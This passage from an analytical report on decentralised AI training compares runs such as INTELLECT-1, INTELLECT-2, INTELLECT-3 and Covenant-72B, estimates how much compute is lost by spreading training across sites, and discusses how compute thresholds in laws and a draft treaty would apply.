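The trainer multiplies a token's contribution by r if r is between 0.5 and 5, and ignores the token otherwise. If a token's probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3 since it was written, r is 1.5. If its probability has fallen from 0.2 to 0.02, r is 0.1, so the trainer ignores it. The software also discards any attempt written with more than eight versions of the weights. In an early test with a lag of eight cycles, training collapsed with GSPO but not with CISPO, the algorithm the team was using at the time.

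### What INTELLECT-2 achieved

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model from Alibaba. Prime Intellect trained it on 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming tasks, in several runs over two weeks. More than 800 nodes contributed, and in December 2025 Epoch AI still called it the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run. Only the generation of answers to the training tasks was decentralised. Prime Intellect updated the weights on its own trusted cluster.

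In the run with shorter answers, the first file of attempts arrived about 10 minutes after the weights went out, and checking it usually took less than a minute. A full batch was ready after 22 minutes, the same time the trainer needed per cycle. With longer answers, a batch took 29 minutes and the trainer needed 21, yet the team reports very little idle time in either run. Much of the surrounding software exists to catch volunteers who cheat, for example by running a smaller model.

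Jaghouar and colleagues report that generating used 4 to 4.5 times as much compute as training. They call this a ratio of FLOP, but it probably measures how much the chips could have done in the time they ran. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per weight, and training on it takes about six. For the ratio to hold in operations performed, the workers would have had to generate more than 13 tokens for every token the trainer used. Discarded attempts explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

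Kryś and colleagues give a far higher ratio, saying that reinforcement learning can easily need 1,000 forward passes for each backward pass. They seem to count every generated token as a separate forward pass, although one backward pass covers an entire attempt. The ratio is a poor guide to how many chips each job needs.

The model itself improved only slightly:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
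| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The largest gain, on AIME 2024, was less than one problem out of 30. Prime Intellect also wanted users to be able to set how long the model thinks, but the model didn't learn to keep to the requested length. Kryś and colleagues mention a separate benchmarking study in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than QwQ-32B. They say it is unclear whether the cause was the decentralised training or flaws common to reinforcement learning work.

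Prime Intellect's explanation is that QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left little room for improvement. That is plausible, and scores on the training problems did rise significantly. But starting from a model with little room to improve makes INTELLECT-2 weak evidence about how good a model scattered machines can produce. The run is still good evidence that hundreds of them can keep a trainer supplied.

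### Why INTELLECT-3 ran in one place

INTELLECT-3 improved much more, but Prime Intellect trained it on a single cluster of 512 Nvidia H200 chips with 400 Gbps links. The model is a mixture of experts with 106 billion parameters, of which each token uses 12 billion. Prime Intellect built it from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, by the Chinese company Z.ai. INTELLECT-3 outscored Z.ai's own finished version of that model by 88.0 to 82.0 on AIME 2025, 69.3 to 61.5 on LiveCodeBench and 81.9 to 73.9 on MMLU-Pro. Not all of the gain came from reinforcement learning, because Prime Intellect first fine-tuned the model on a large set of worked examples.

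Senghaas and colleagues don't say why they used one cluster. The time needed to send the weights probably wouldn't have been enough on its own to force them to. The weights take up 212 GB in 16-bit numbers, and sending them at the speed INTELLECT-2 reached would take about 48 minutes. A cycle of INTELLECT-3 took 25 minutes, so the workers would have been about two cycles behind, well within the limit of eight.

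The fine-tuning stage is a more likely reason. It used ordinary data-parallel training across all 512 chips, which would have been very slow over the internet. Once the team had rented the cluster for fine-tuning, it had little reason to look for other machines. The reinforcement learning tasks were also more complicated than INTELLECT-2's. In some, the model worked through a software project in up to 200 turns and ran commands in an isolated test environment. Prime Intellect kept more than 20,000 prepared environments for this, which are easier to manage in one place.

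For the reinforcement learning itself, the team used 60 machines with eight chips each, 16 for training and 44 for generating, a split close to INTELLECT-2's. The fast network also helped with generating by letting workers switch to new weights in the middle of an attempt. Without this switching, a cycle took more than twice as long.

The INTELLECT-3 run shows only that asynchronous training works at this size when the links are fast. Epoch AI thinks its success will help make larger decentralised runs possible. The software can in principle run workers in several clusters, which supports this view.

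### What this means for FLOP thresholds

Lawmakers and treaty drafters mostly had pre-training in mind when they set thresholds in FLOP. In pre-training, operations are simple to count and chips spend much of their time on arithmetic. Epoch AI assumes that a frontier data centre runs at 30 per cent of peak speed. At that rate, a regulator who counts the operations the chips could have performed gets a figure only about three times the number they did perform.

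Reinforcement learning leaves much more of the chips' capacity unused than pre-training does. A chip that generates text writes one token at a time and has to read the model's weights from memory for each, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory. In INTELLECT-3's training, the 352 chips that generated attempts could have performed about 5 × 10^20 FLOP in a 25-minute cycle. Even if every one of the 4,096 attempts had reached the maximum length of 65,536 tokens, writing them would have taken only 2 × 12 billion × 268 million, or about 6 × 10^18 FLOP. That is roughly 1 per cent of what the chips could have done, though discarded attempts would raise it somewhat.

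How compute is counted could decide whether a run is legal under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which caps further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP. INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning would take at least 67 days to reach that cap if only the operations performed are counted, again leaving aside discarded attempts. It would take about two and a half days if all 480 chips are counted at their peak 16-bit speed.

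If reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of training, a threshold that counts operations will become looser over time, even if nobody changes the number. There is some reason to expect that growth, because INTELLECT-3's test scores were still rising when the run ended, which suggests that more compute would have improved the model further. A rule also has to specify whether generating outputs counts as training. California's law includes reinforcement learning in its total, but if regulators read that as covering only the weight updates, they would leave out the generation, which occupies most of the chips.

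A separate difficulty is that reinforcement learning can start from a model someone else has pre-trained. INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3 both did, so Alibaba and Z.ai probably used most of the compute behind them. Going by the trainer's work and the team's ratio, two full weeks of INTELLECT-2's cycles at 10,000 tokens per attempt would come to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the draft treaty's cap on such further training. INTELLECT-2's small gains don't suggest that the cap is too loose, but the model it started from had little room left to improve.

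The lighter traffic also affects proposals to slow AI development by restricting the connections between servers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that these limits may slow reinforcement learning less than governments hope, but that stricter checks on what the servers are doing could probably delay developers by at least a year.

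## How large are the models trained this way so far?

The largest model pre-trained over slow links with published details has 72 billion parameters, and one group claims to have trained one with 107 billion. The table lists the main pre-training runs, so it leaves out INTELLECT-2, whose scattered machines only generated answers for reinforcement learning. The FLOP figures are calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens, and nearly every other number comes from the people who did the training.

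| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Sites | Links | Method | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 machines with 8 H100s each, three continents | 0.5–4 Gbps | DiLoCo, H = 100, 8-bit | Prime Intellect |
| DiLoCoX-107B | Mid-2025 | 107 billion | – | – | – | 1 Gbps | Sharding, local steps, compression | Its developers |
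| Pluralis public run | 2025 | 7.5 billion | – | – | Over 1,700 consumer graphics cards | From 80 Mbps | Sharding, compressed activations | Pluralis Research |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Invited participants | Internet | DeMo | Covenant AI, a rival |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 groups of at least 8 B200s | 500 Mbps down, 110 up (as reported) | SparseLoCo, H = 30 | Covenant AI |
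| Google's four-region run | April 2026 | 12 billion | – | – | Four US regions | 2–5 Gbps | Decoupled DiLoCo | Google |
| Core Automation's run | November 2026 | About 32 billion | – | – | Two sites about 9,000 miles apart | – | – | Core Automation |

### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect first tried DiLoCo on a model with 1.1 billion parameters. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) describes that test, in which four machines, each with eight H100s, exchanged updates every 500 steps. The company then trained a model nine times that size. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the run, which lasted from 10 October to 22 November 2024. It began with four machines and grew to 14, or 112 H100s, in up to eight data centres across North America, Europe and Asia. Thirty providers lent the machines.

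The team chose 100 local steps as a cautious setting. Combined with rounding from 32 bits to 8, this cut the traffic 400-fold. Each machine took about 38 minutes over its 100 steps and then stopped while the exchange ran. The exchange took much longer when the machines were further apart:

| Where the machines were | Median exchange time | Time spent computing | Share of peak chip speed used |
|---|---|---|---|
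| No exchange (baseline) | – | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| Three continents | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

Epoch AI puts the exchange at 7 minutes, slightly under the median for three continents.

The times also give a rough idea of how fast the connections were. The machines averaged their updates around a ring, which requires each of 14 machines to send about 18.6 GB for a model of this size at 8 bits. Doing that in 469 seconds takes a little over 300 Mbps, well below the 4 Gbps of the best links. The slowest connection limits the speed of the whole ring, so the team's software kept measuring the links and reordering the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible. Even so, connections sometimes slowed for no visible reason, and some exchanges took twice the median time. On 100 Mbps lines,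 the same exchange would take about 25 minutes, and the machines would spend about 60 per cent of the time computing.

These percentages leave out stoppages. The final phase of training began at step 74,700, about 80 per cent of the way through, so the run had roughly 93,000 steps. At 38 minutes per hundred steps, computing would have taken about 25 of the run's 42 days, and exchanges at the three-continent speed another five. The remaining 12 or so presumably went on restarts, pauses and other interruptions, although this estimate assumes that every step took the published average time.

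The team deliberately paused training for 30 to 60 minutes whenever a new machine joined, so that the machine could copy the model. The software could have kept training going, but new machines then caused small jumps in the error. Machines joined only every few days, so the team preferred to pause. The run survived the loss of single machines, but when four of 12 disappeared at once, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy.

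Jaghouar and colleagues had no centrally trained twin of INTELLECT-1 to compare it with, so they used published models of similar size. I have added the compute for each by the same rule as above:

| Model | FLOP | MMLU (knowledge) | HellaSwag (endings) | ARC-Challenge (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 4.2 × 10^22 | 35.1 | 78.2 | 50.4 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6.0 × 10^22 | 37.5 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
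| Falcon-7B | 6.3 × 10^22 | 26.2 | 78.2 | 47.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 7.8 × 10^22 | 46.9 | 81.1 | 56.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 45.3 | 78.6 | 54.1 |

INTELLECT-1 beat Falcon-7B, the closest model in compute, on two tests out of three. It did worse than all four comparison models on HellaSwag, perhaps partly because a fifth of its training text was computer code for most of the run. These results are less impressive than they look, because the other models date from 2023 and INTELLECT-1 learned from newer and better-filtered text. For a fairer comparison by date, Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on its index of general capability, similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller Chinese model trained with a similar amount of compute at around the same time. This is some evidence that the loss from spreading the run was modest, but it rests on a single pair of models trained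 on different data.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI's run used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and about 1.7 times as much as Consilience 40B. Sarfi and colleagues call it roughly seven times the scale of the previous largest run, which is right if scale means parameter count and the comparison is with INTELLECT-1.

Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join without permission, and participants earned rewards through a blockchain called Bittensor. A program called a validator decided whose work counted. After each round it tested a sample of the updates by measuring how much each one reduced the model's error on a small batch of text. It also compared an update's effect on the text the participant was supposed to have trained on with its effect on other text, which helped catch people who had copied someone else's update. Participants never connected to one another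 directly; they uploaded their updates to commercial cloud storage and downloaded the chosen ones from there.

At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with a limit of 20 per round. Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes for computing and about 70 seconds for everything else, so 94.5 per cent of the time went into computing. Because the 20-minute window was fixed, this figure counts participants who finished early and waited as computing. The equivalent figure for INTELLECT-1, a model a seventh of the size, was about 83 per cent.

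The 94.5 per cent figure excludes a larger loss. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and only 16.9 had theirs included, so nearly a third of the submitted work never reached the model. Some updates failed the validator's checks, and others were surplus because the organisers kept more participants than they needed so they could replace dropouts quickly. A state running its own chips would have little need for either precaution.

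Fewer participants joined than planned, so the team extended the training schedule by holding the inner learning rate steady for 13,500 steps in the middle of the run. The error began to level off after about 110,000 steps, and lowering the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 helped. DiLoCo-type methods have more settings to get right than standard training, and runs of this size are too expensive to repeat many times.

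Lidin and colleagues compared the finished model with Meta's Llama-2-70B and with K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project. Developers trained both of these in ordinary clusters. The tests are multiple-choice questions on science, common sense and general knowledge, and the scores are percentages:

| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
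| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Average | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B beat Llama-2-70B on two of seven tests and came within two points of it on average, using 57 per cent as much compute. Lidin and colleagues think the remaining differences come mainly from the data and training recipe, and suggest that methods like theirs can scale to the largest training runs.

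The comparison with Llama 2 is limited evidence, because Llama 2 came out in July 2023 and developers have since learned to get far more from the same compute. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a good centralized run with Covenant-72B's compute two years later should match a 2023 model trained with about nine times as much, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Covenant-72B scored slightly below Llama 2, which was trained with 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The scores fit equally well with a several-fold loss of efficiency from spreading the run across sites, or with no such loss and a less than ideal training recipe. K2 suggests that the recipe is the reason, since its developers trained it centrally with slightly more compute than Covenant-72B and got almost the same average score.

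The results are similarly mixed after fine-tuning for conversation. The chat version of Covenant-72B scored higher than K2's on competition mathematics (26.3 against 19.1) but much lower on school mathematics (63.9 against 79.0) and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (55.0 against 69.8). Different fine-tuning data could explain much of both the higher and the lower scores.

### Consilience 40B and the Pluralis run

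Nous Research trained Consilience 40B on its Psyche network using its own method, DeMo. Training on 1.2 trillion tokens took nearly five times the compute of INTELLECT-1, yet Consilience scored lower than INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests run by Lidin and colleagues. It got 24.2 per cent on MMLU, about what random guessing would give on questions with four options.

DeMo can't confidently be blamed for Consilience's weak scores. Lidin and colleagues describe the run as still in progress and tested a checkpoint from its first stage. Developers normally lower the learning rate at the end of a run, which improves scores considerably, and this checkpoint had not had that benefit. The testers were also competitors of Consilience's developers. Still, Consilience is the largest application of DeMo in the table, and its scores don't support the idea that DeMo's good results at 1 billion parameters carry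 over to 40 billion.

Pluralis Research's public run was smaller but used by far the weakest hardware. More than 1,700 consumer graphics cards around the world helped train a 7.5-billion-parameter model, on connections as slow as 80 Mbps, according to Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*. The cards formed a pipeline like SWARM's, with several cards holding each group of layers.

Snewin calculates that sending one layer's activations for a passage of about 4,000 tokens would take about 5 seconds at 100 Mbps, while even a weak T4 chip needs only about 0.3 seconds to process the passage. Pluralis's subspace compression cuts the sending time to 0.05 seconds.

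Cards that held the same layers also had to average their gradients. They compressed the gradients 64-fold, from about 800 MB to 12.5 MB per layer, by writing each large gradient matrix as the product of two thin ones.

The averaging often failed. Some cards averaged with only a tenth of their partners because others had dropped out or joined late. Retrying every failed exchange would have been too slow, so the team let the copies drift apart and averaged a small part of the weights themselves every five steps to reduce the differences. Cards that joined had to download 2.4 GB for each layer they held, and could take part while up to five rounds out of date.

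Pluralis's public run is the best public evidence that very small sites on slow lines can share a model, which matters for a state whose sites are too small to hold a whole one. It is weaker evidence of how much training such sites can do. Epoch AI's December 2025 list of the largest decentralised pre-training runs included Pluralis's separate 8-billion-parameter model but not the public run, which suggests that the public run used less compute.

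### Runs between large data centres

A training run by Google is the clearest sign that a frontier developer can use these methods over real long-distance links. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbps, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. Douillard describes this bandwidth as fairly easy to get from existing internet connections between data centres. In a separate simulation with eight data centres, standard training needed 198 Gbps and Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gbps.

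The 20-fold speed-up is measured against a method that performs terribly on such links, so it doesn't show how the run compares with one in a single building. The controlled tests in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* are better evidence on that question, and quality held up in them. The largest test by compute trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which comes to 3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is half the compute of INTELLECT-1 and a sixteenth of Covenant-72B's. The largest by parameters trained a 9-billion-parameter model on only 141 billion tokens, which comes to about 8 × 10^21 FLOP. The best evidence that spreading a run across sites does little harm to quality therefore comes from runs much smaller than the largest.

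Core Automation reported in November 2026 that it had trained a model with roughly 32 billion parameters on two sites about 9,000 miles apart. The result is self-reported. The distance hardly matters if sites exchange updates every few minutes, since a signal in optical fibre covers 9,000 miles in about 0.07 seconds. The number of sites is a bigger limitation, because with only two there is little difference between the replicas to average out, and each site has just one other update to download. A network of dozens of small sites has neither advantage.

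### The claim of 107 billion parameters

At least one model trained this way has more parameters than Covenant-72B. *DiLoCoX* (2025) presents a system for training across poorly connected clusters and concludes that it can pre-train a 107-billion-parameter model "over a 1Gbps network" 357 times as fast as the method it is compared with. The paper calls this the largest model trained on decentralised clusters, to its authors' knowledge.

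In March 2026, while Covenant-72B was getting attention, the cryptocurrency company 0G Labs (2026) claimed the record for this model in a press release, saying it had trained the model in July 2025 with technology developed with China Mobile. The release goes further than the paper in several ways. The paper describes a "1Gbps network", which the release turns into "ordinary 1 Gbps internet connections" and "standard consumer bandwidth". A 1 Gbps network could be machines in one building with capped connection speeds, and most home connections upload far more slowly. The release also presents the 357-fold gain in speed as a gain in communication efficiency, which is a different quantity. The company calls the research peer-reviewed but says only that it was published on a preprint server.

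The 0G Labs release gives the size of the model but not the number of training tokens, so the training compute is unknown. Training a 107-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about a third more than Covenant-72B. Training it for a few thousand steps to test the software would take a tiny fraction of that. 0G Labs has begun retraining the model in public and promises to release the weights, checkpoints and benchmarks, which would settle the question. Until then, it is safer to treat Covenant-72B as the largest run.

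### Growth and the gap to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for the largest decentralised training projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Compute for frontier runs was growing about fivefold a year. The largest decentralised pre-training runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which Epoch AI put at a thousand times less than the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends held, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will hold that long. It thinks the networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, enough to continue the trend for three to six years.

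Recent growth already looks slower than the trend. From INTELLECT-1 in November 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, the largest run grew eightfold in about 16 months, or roughly fivefold a year. The frontier is growing at the same rate, so the gap would not be closing. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and a single ambitious project could change the estimate. Still, a slowdown would be unsurprising, because the earlier projects started from almost nothing.

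The thousandfold gap is now out of date. Two estimates put the compute a developer could have used for a training run by late 2026 at about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 5,500 times what Covenant-72B used, though neither refers to a known run. The first takes a thousand times the top of Epoch AI's range, 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and adds eleven months of growth at fivefold a year. The second assumes a 100-day run at a frontier site such as Microsoft's Fairwater in Atlanta, which Epoch AI estimates can do about 3 × 10^20 useful FLOP per second.

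The gap looks smaller when Epoch AI compares networks instead of runs. It gives Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than the frontier sites. The run's own numbers give a much lower speed of about 8 × 10^16 FLOP per second, nearly 4,000 times slower than the frontier. That estimate is based on 20 participants, each processing 393,000 tokens per step and completing 30 steps in 20 minutes. Epoch AI's figure is close to the chips' theoretical peak on 8-bit numbers, which may explain the difference.

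For a treaty, a model's distance from the legal limit matters more than its distance from the frontier. Training Covenant-72B took almost half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training, and both it and INTELLECT-1 were far above the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft would require approval. The sites were also small. The draft would allow up to 16 H100s without registration, and each INTELLECT-1 machine had eight, though some of the machines shared a data centre. A Covenant participant with the minimum hardware, eight B200s, had the speed of about 18 H100s and would have been just over that limit.

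## How much compute is lost by spreading a run?

A run spread over slow links wastes compute in two ways. Chips wait while data travels, and the link budget measures this loss. Even when chips never wait, each operation improves the model less than it would in one cluster, mainly because the replicas drift apart between exchanges. Monitoring software does not record this second loss, which can be found only by comparing the finished model with one trained the standard way.

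Prime Intellect's 2024 test, *OpenDiLoCo*, gives figures for both the time lost to waiting and the compute lost to weaker learning. Its four machines, in Canada, Finland and two US states, computed for 500 steps, or 67.5 minutes, between exchanges and spent about 5 minutes on each exchange, so waiting took up 6.9 per cent of the time. With the same 500 local steps, the team's model reached a perplexity of 11.14. Standard training reached 10.52 with the same compute and 11.85 with a quarter of it. If perplexity falls smoothly between those two points, standard training would have needed only about half the compute to reach 11.14.

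The efficiency factor, which accounts for weaker learning, is the compute a single well-connected cluster would need for the same result, divided by the compute the spread-out run used. It was about 0.5 for this run. With 125 local steps instead of 500, perplexity was 10.76 and the factor was about 0.77.

### The scaling study

The most careful measurements come from Charles and colleagues at Google (NeurIPS 2025). They trained models of seven sizes, up to 2.4 billion parameters, both the standard way and with DiLoCo on one, two, four and eight replicas. DiLoCo used H = 30, and every run used 20 tokens per parameter. They searched for the best learning rates and batch size for every combination. The replicas split a fixed batch between them, so all runs of a given model size processed the same amount of text and used the same compute. Any difference in error on held-out text therefore comes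 from how well the method learns.

They then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. A full search over settings would have taken too much compute at those sizes, so they predicted the settings from the smaller models. The table gives the error of standard training and how much higher or lower DiLoCo's error was.

| Parameters | Standard training | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
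| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | 2.950 | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

Charles and colleagues found that adding replicas made the model worse, but less so for larger models. With two replicas, DiLoCo beat standard training for models with 2.4 billion parameters or more. They conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to standard training as models grow.

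That conclusion is well supported up to 2.4 billion parameters and weaker above that. With four replicas, the gap was 0.26 per cent at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27 per cent at 4 billion and 0.29 per cent at 10 billion, so it stopped shrinking. The paper prints 0.18 per cent for the 4-billion model, but the gap calculated from its reported errors is 0.27. Imperfect settings at the two largest sizes could explain this pattern, or the benefit of size may level off. No eight-replica run above 2.4 billion parameters is available to help decide between these explanations.

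### From error to compute

An error 1 per cent higher can mean a considerable loss of compute, because error falls very slowly as compute grows. With standard training, going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion parameters took 3.4 times as much compute and cut the error by only 5.4 per cent. One can estimate the compute lost by working out how small a model would have reached the same error with standard training. Charles and colleagues don't do this, but their figures for standard training allow a rough estimate.

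The 550-million-parameter model trained on eight replicas reached an error of 2.698. Standard training reached 2.784 with 335 million parameters and 2.653 with 550 million. By interpolation on a logarithmic scale, standard training would have reached 2.698 with about 463 million. With 20 tokens per parameter, compute is 6 × N × 20N, so it grows with the square of the number of parameters N. The smaller model needs (463/550)², or 71 per cent, of the larger model's compute. Training on eight replicas therefore used about 1.4 times as much compute as standard training would have needed to reach the same error.

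The same arithmetic gives these multiples for the other sizes:

| Parameters | Compute used, 4 replicas | Compute used, 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 1.3× | 1.8× |
| 180 million | 1.2× | 1.6× |
| 550 million | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1× | 1.4× |
| 2.4 billion | 1.06× | 1.3× |
| 4 billion | 1.06× | – |
| 10 billion | 1.09× | – |

With eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters, the efficiency factor is about 0.8. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports that, at 1.5 billion parameters, DiLoCo's perplexity was 4.5 per cent worse than standard training's. Applying the slope from Google's table to that gap gives a multiple of about 1.4, which agrees fairly well with the 2.4-billion-parameter result.

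The error curve flattens as models grow, so the same percentage gap in error corresponds to a larger gap in compute. An error 1 per cent higher corresponds to about 24 per cent more compute at 2.4 billion parameters and about 34 per cent more at 10 billion. The compute gap may therefore not shrink even if the error gap does. Nobody has measured either gap at the sizes a covert programme would want.

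The loss also depends on the baseline. A developer with one good cluster can run DiLoCo with a single replica, which beat standard training at every model size. Eight replicas used 1.5 times as much compute as a single replica at 550 million parameters and 1.4 times as much at 2.4 billion. However, the table shows standard training at its best batch size, which is fairly small, so the run takes many steps in sequence. A developer in a hurry uses larger batches to finish in fewer steps. Charles and colleagues found that standard training gets worse quickly as batches grow, while DiLoCo barely does, and that at large enough batches even eight replicas beat standard training. A spread-out run therefore loses less against a central run on the same deadline than the table suggests.

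### Longer gaps between exchanges

The study also tried values of H from 1 to 300. The error was highest at H = 1, perhaps because the outer momentum then acts at every step on top of AdamW's own. Above H = 1, the error rose with H, but more slowly for larger models. Charles and colleagues infer that large models can synchronise quite rarely.

In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained a 178-million-parameter model on eight replicas, tuning each setting separately. The error was 2.950 with 30 steps between synchronisations (H = 30), 2.957 at H = 60, 2.976 at 120 and 3.008 at 240. Going by their standard runs at two sizes, the three longer intervals would need roughly 6, 23 and 58 per cent more compute than H = 30 to reach the same error. A state could therefore double H from 30 to 60 with little extra compute, but going to 240 would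 take much more, at least for a small model.

It isn't clear that larger models tolerate a high H better. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, raising H to 1,000 made little difference to a 160-million-parameter model but noticeably hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion, the opposite of Google's trend. However, the 160-million model was trained on different text from the 600-million one, and Google didn't test H above 300. The 1.1-billion-parameter model in *OpenDiLoCo* was also badly hurt by an H of 500. The paper suggests the cause was a larger batch, which left the replicas with only a quarter as many exchanges for the same number of tokens as in the smaller experiment.

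### Why extra replicas teach the model less

When replicas split a fixed batch, each processes less text per step, so its gradients are noisier. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) analyses a version of DiLoCo that uses plain gradient steps both inside the replicas and between them. In that analysis, adding replicas always helps if each keeps its own full batch, but several replicas produce more noise than one if the total batch stays fixed.

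AdamW makes this worse. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) attributes the loss partly to the running averages that each replica estimates from its own small batches, and partly to the rescaling that the optimiser applies before the replicas are averaged. Suppose two replicas compute gradients of 10 and −2 for the same weight. Standard training averages them to 4 and uses that to update the weight. An optimiser that used only the sign of each gradient would move the weight equally far in opposite directions, and averaging would cancel the two moves. AdamW has a weaker version of this effect because it makes small and large gradients count more equally.

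If this argument is right, a hidden site should use large batches. A site with 16 H100s can, but the total batch then grows with the number of sites, so a given token budget allows fewer steps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* compared giving each of 16 workers a full batch with splitting a fixed batch among them. Full batches let more of the communication overlap with computation but gave somewhat worse perplexity.

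### Results without careful tuning

Google tuned its runs extensively, and other teams have had more trouble. The *OpenDiLoCo* team repeated the original 150-million-parameter experiment. After 88,000 steps, eight replicas with H = 500 matched standard training with the same compute (perplexity 13.73 against 13.68). At 44,000 steps, eight replicas did significantly worse than standard training and used compute less efficiently than four. The team concluded that eight replicas are less efficient than standard training in shorter runs, because extra replicas don't speed up the early phase as a larger batch does. Even the full run is a generous test, like the 2023 original, because it used about 2,500 tokens per parameter.

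The worst published result comes from nanochat, a small open-source program by Andrej Karpathy that covers every stage of building a chatbot. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, used it to train a 550-million-parameter model on eight workers with H = 100. After pre-training, the model scored 0.179 on the program's combined test for base models, against 0.207 with standard training. After fine-tuning for conversation, it fell to the level of guessing:

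| Training method | MMLU (knowledge) | ARC-Easy (science) | Combined chat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard throughout | 33.0% | 43.6% | 0.119 |
| DiLoCo throughout | 24.7% | 24.0% | 0.016 |
| DiLoCo, then standard fine-tuning | 24.5% | 24.7% | 0.014 |

Returning to standard training for the later stages didn't repair the model. Acker and colleagues conclude that the replicas' drift had irreversibly damaged its internal representations, and that the damage barely showed in the pre-training error. If that happened at scale, every estimate based on pre-training error would be too optimistic.

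The nanochat result is better evidence that untuned DiLoCo can train a model badly than that DiLoCo does hidden damage. The model's training error was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than with standard training, while Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 at the same size and number of replicas. The longer H explains some of the difference, but probably not most of it. The nanochat team took its settings from the scaling study instead of searching for its own, and it used the Muon optimiser alongside AdamW inside each worker, which the study had not tested. On Google's error curve, a gap of 0.15 to 0.20 corresponds to wasting two-thirds or more of the compute, so the model was much less well trained. Larger DiLoCo-type models, including Google's decoupled ones and Covenant-72B, have been fine-tuned successfully. The nanochat result also covers only one small model and one configuration.

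A state could partly remedy this by tuning the outer learning rate on small models in one building and reusing it for the large run. According to Charles and colleagues, the best outer learning rate depends on the number of replicas and on H, but hardly at all on model size above about 335 million parameters.

### Epoch AI's rule for many sites

None of these experiments comes near the number of sites a covert network might need, so analysts have to extrapolate. Epoch AI starts from the scaling study and reads it as saying that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to a 1.5-fold cut in compute. This matches the multiple at 550 million parameters when the baseline is a single DiLoCo replica. It then assumes that every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5:

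compute needed = 1.5^(log₈ R) = R^0.195

where R is the number of replicas. Since 10,000 is about 8^4.43, the rule gives 1.5^4.43, or about 6 times the compute of a central run. Each doubling of the number of sites adds about 14 per cent.

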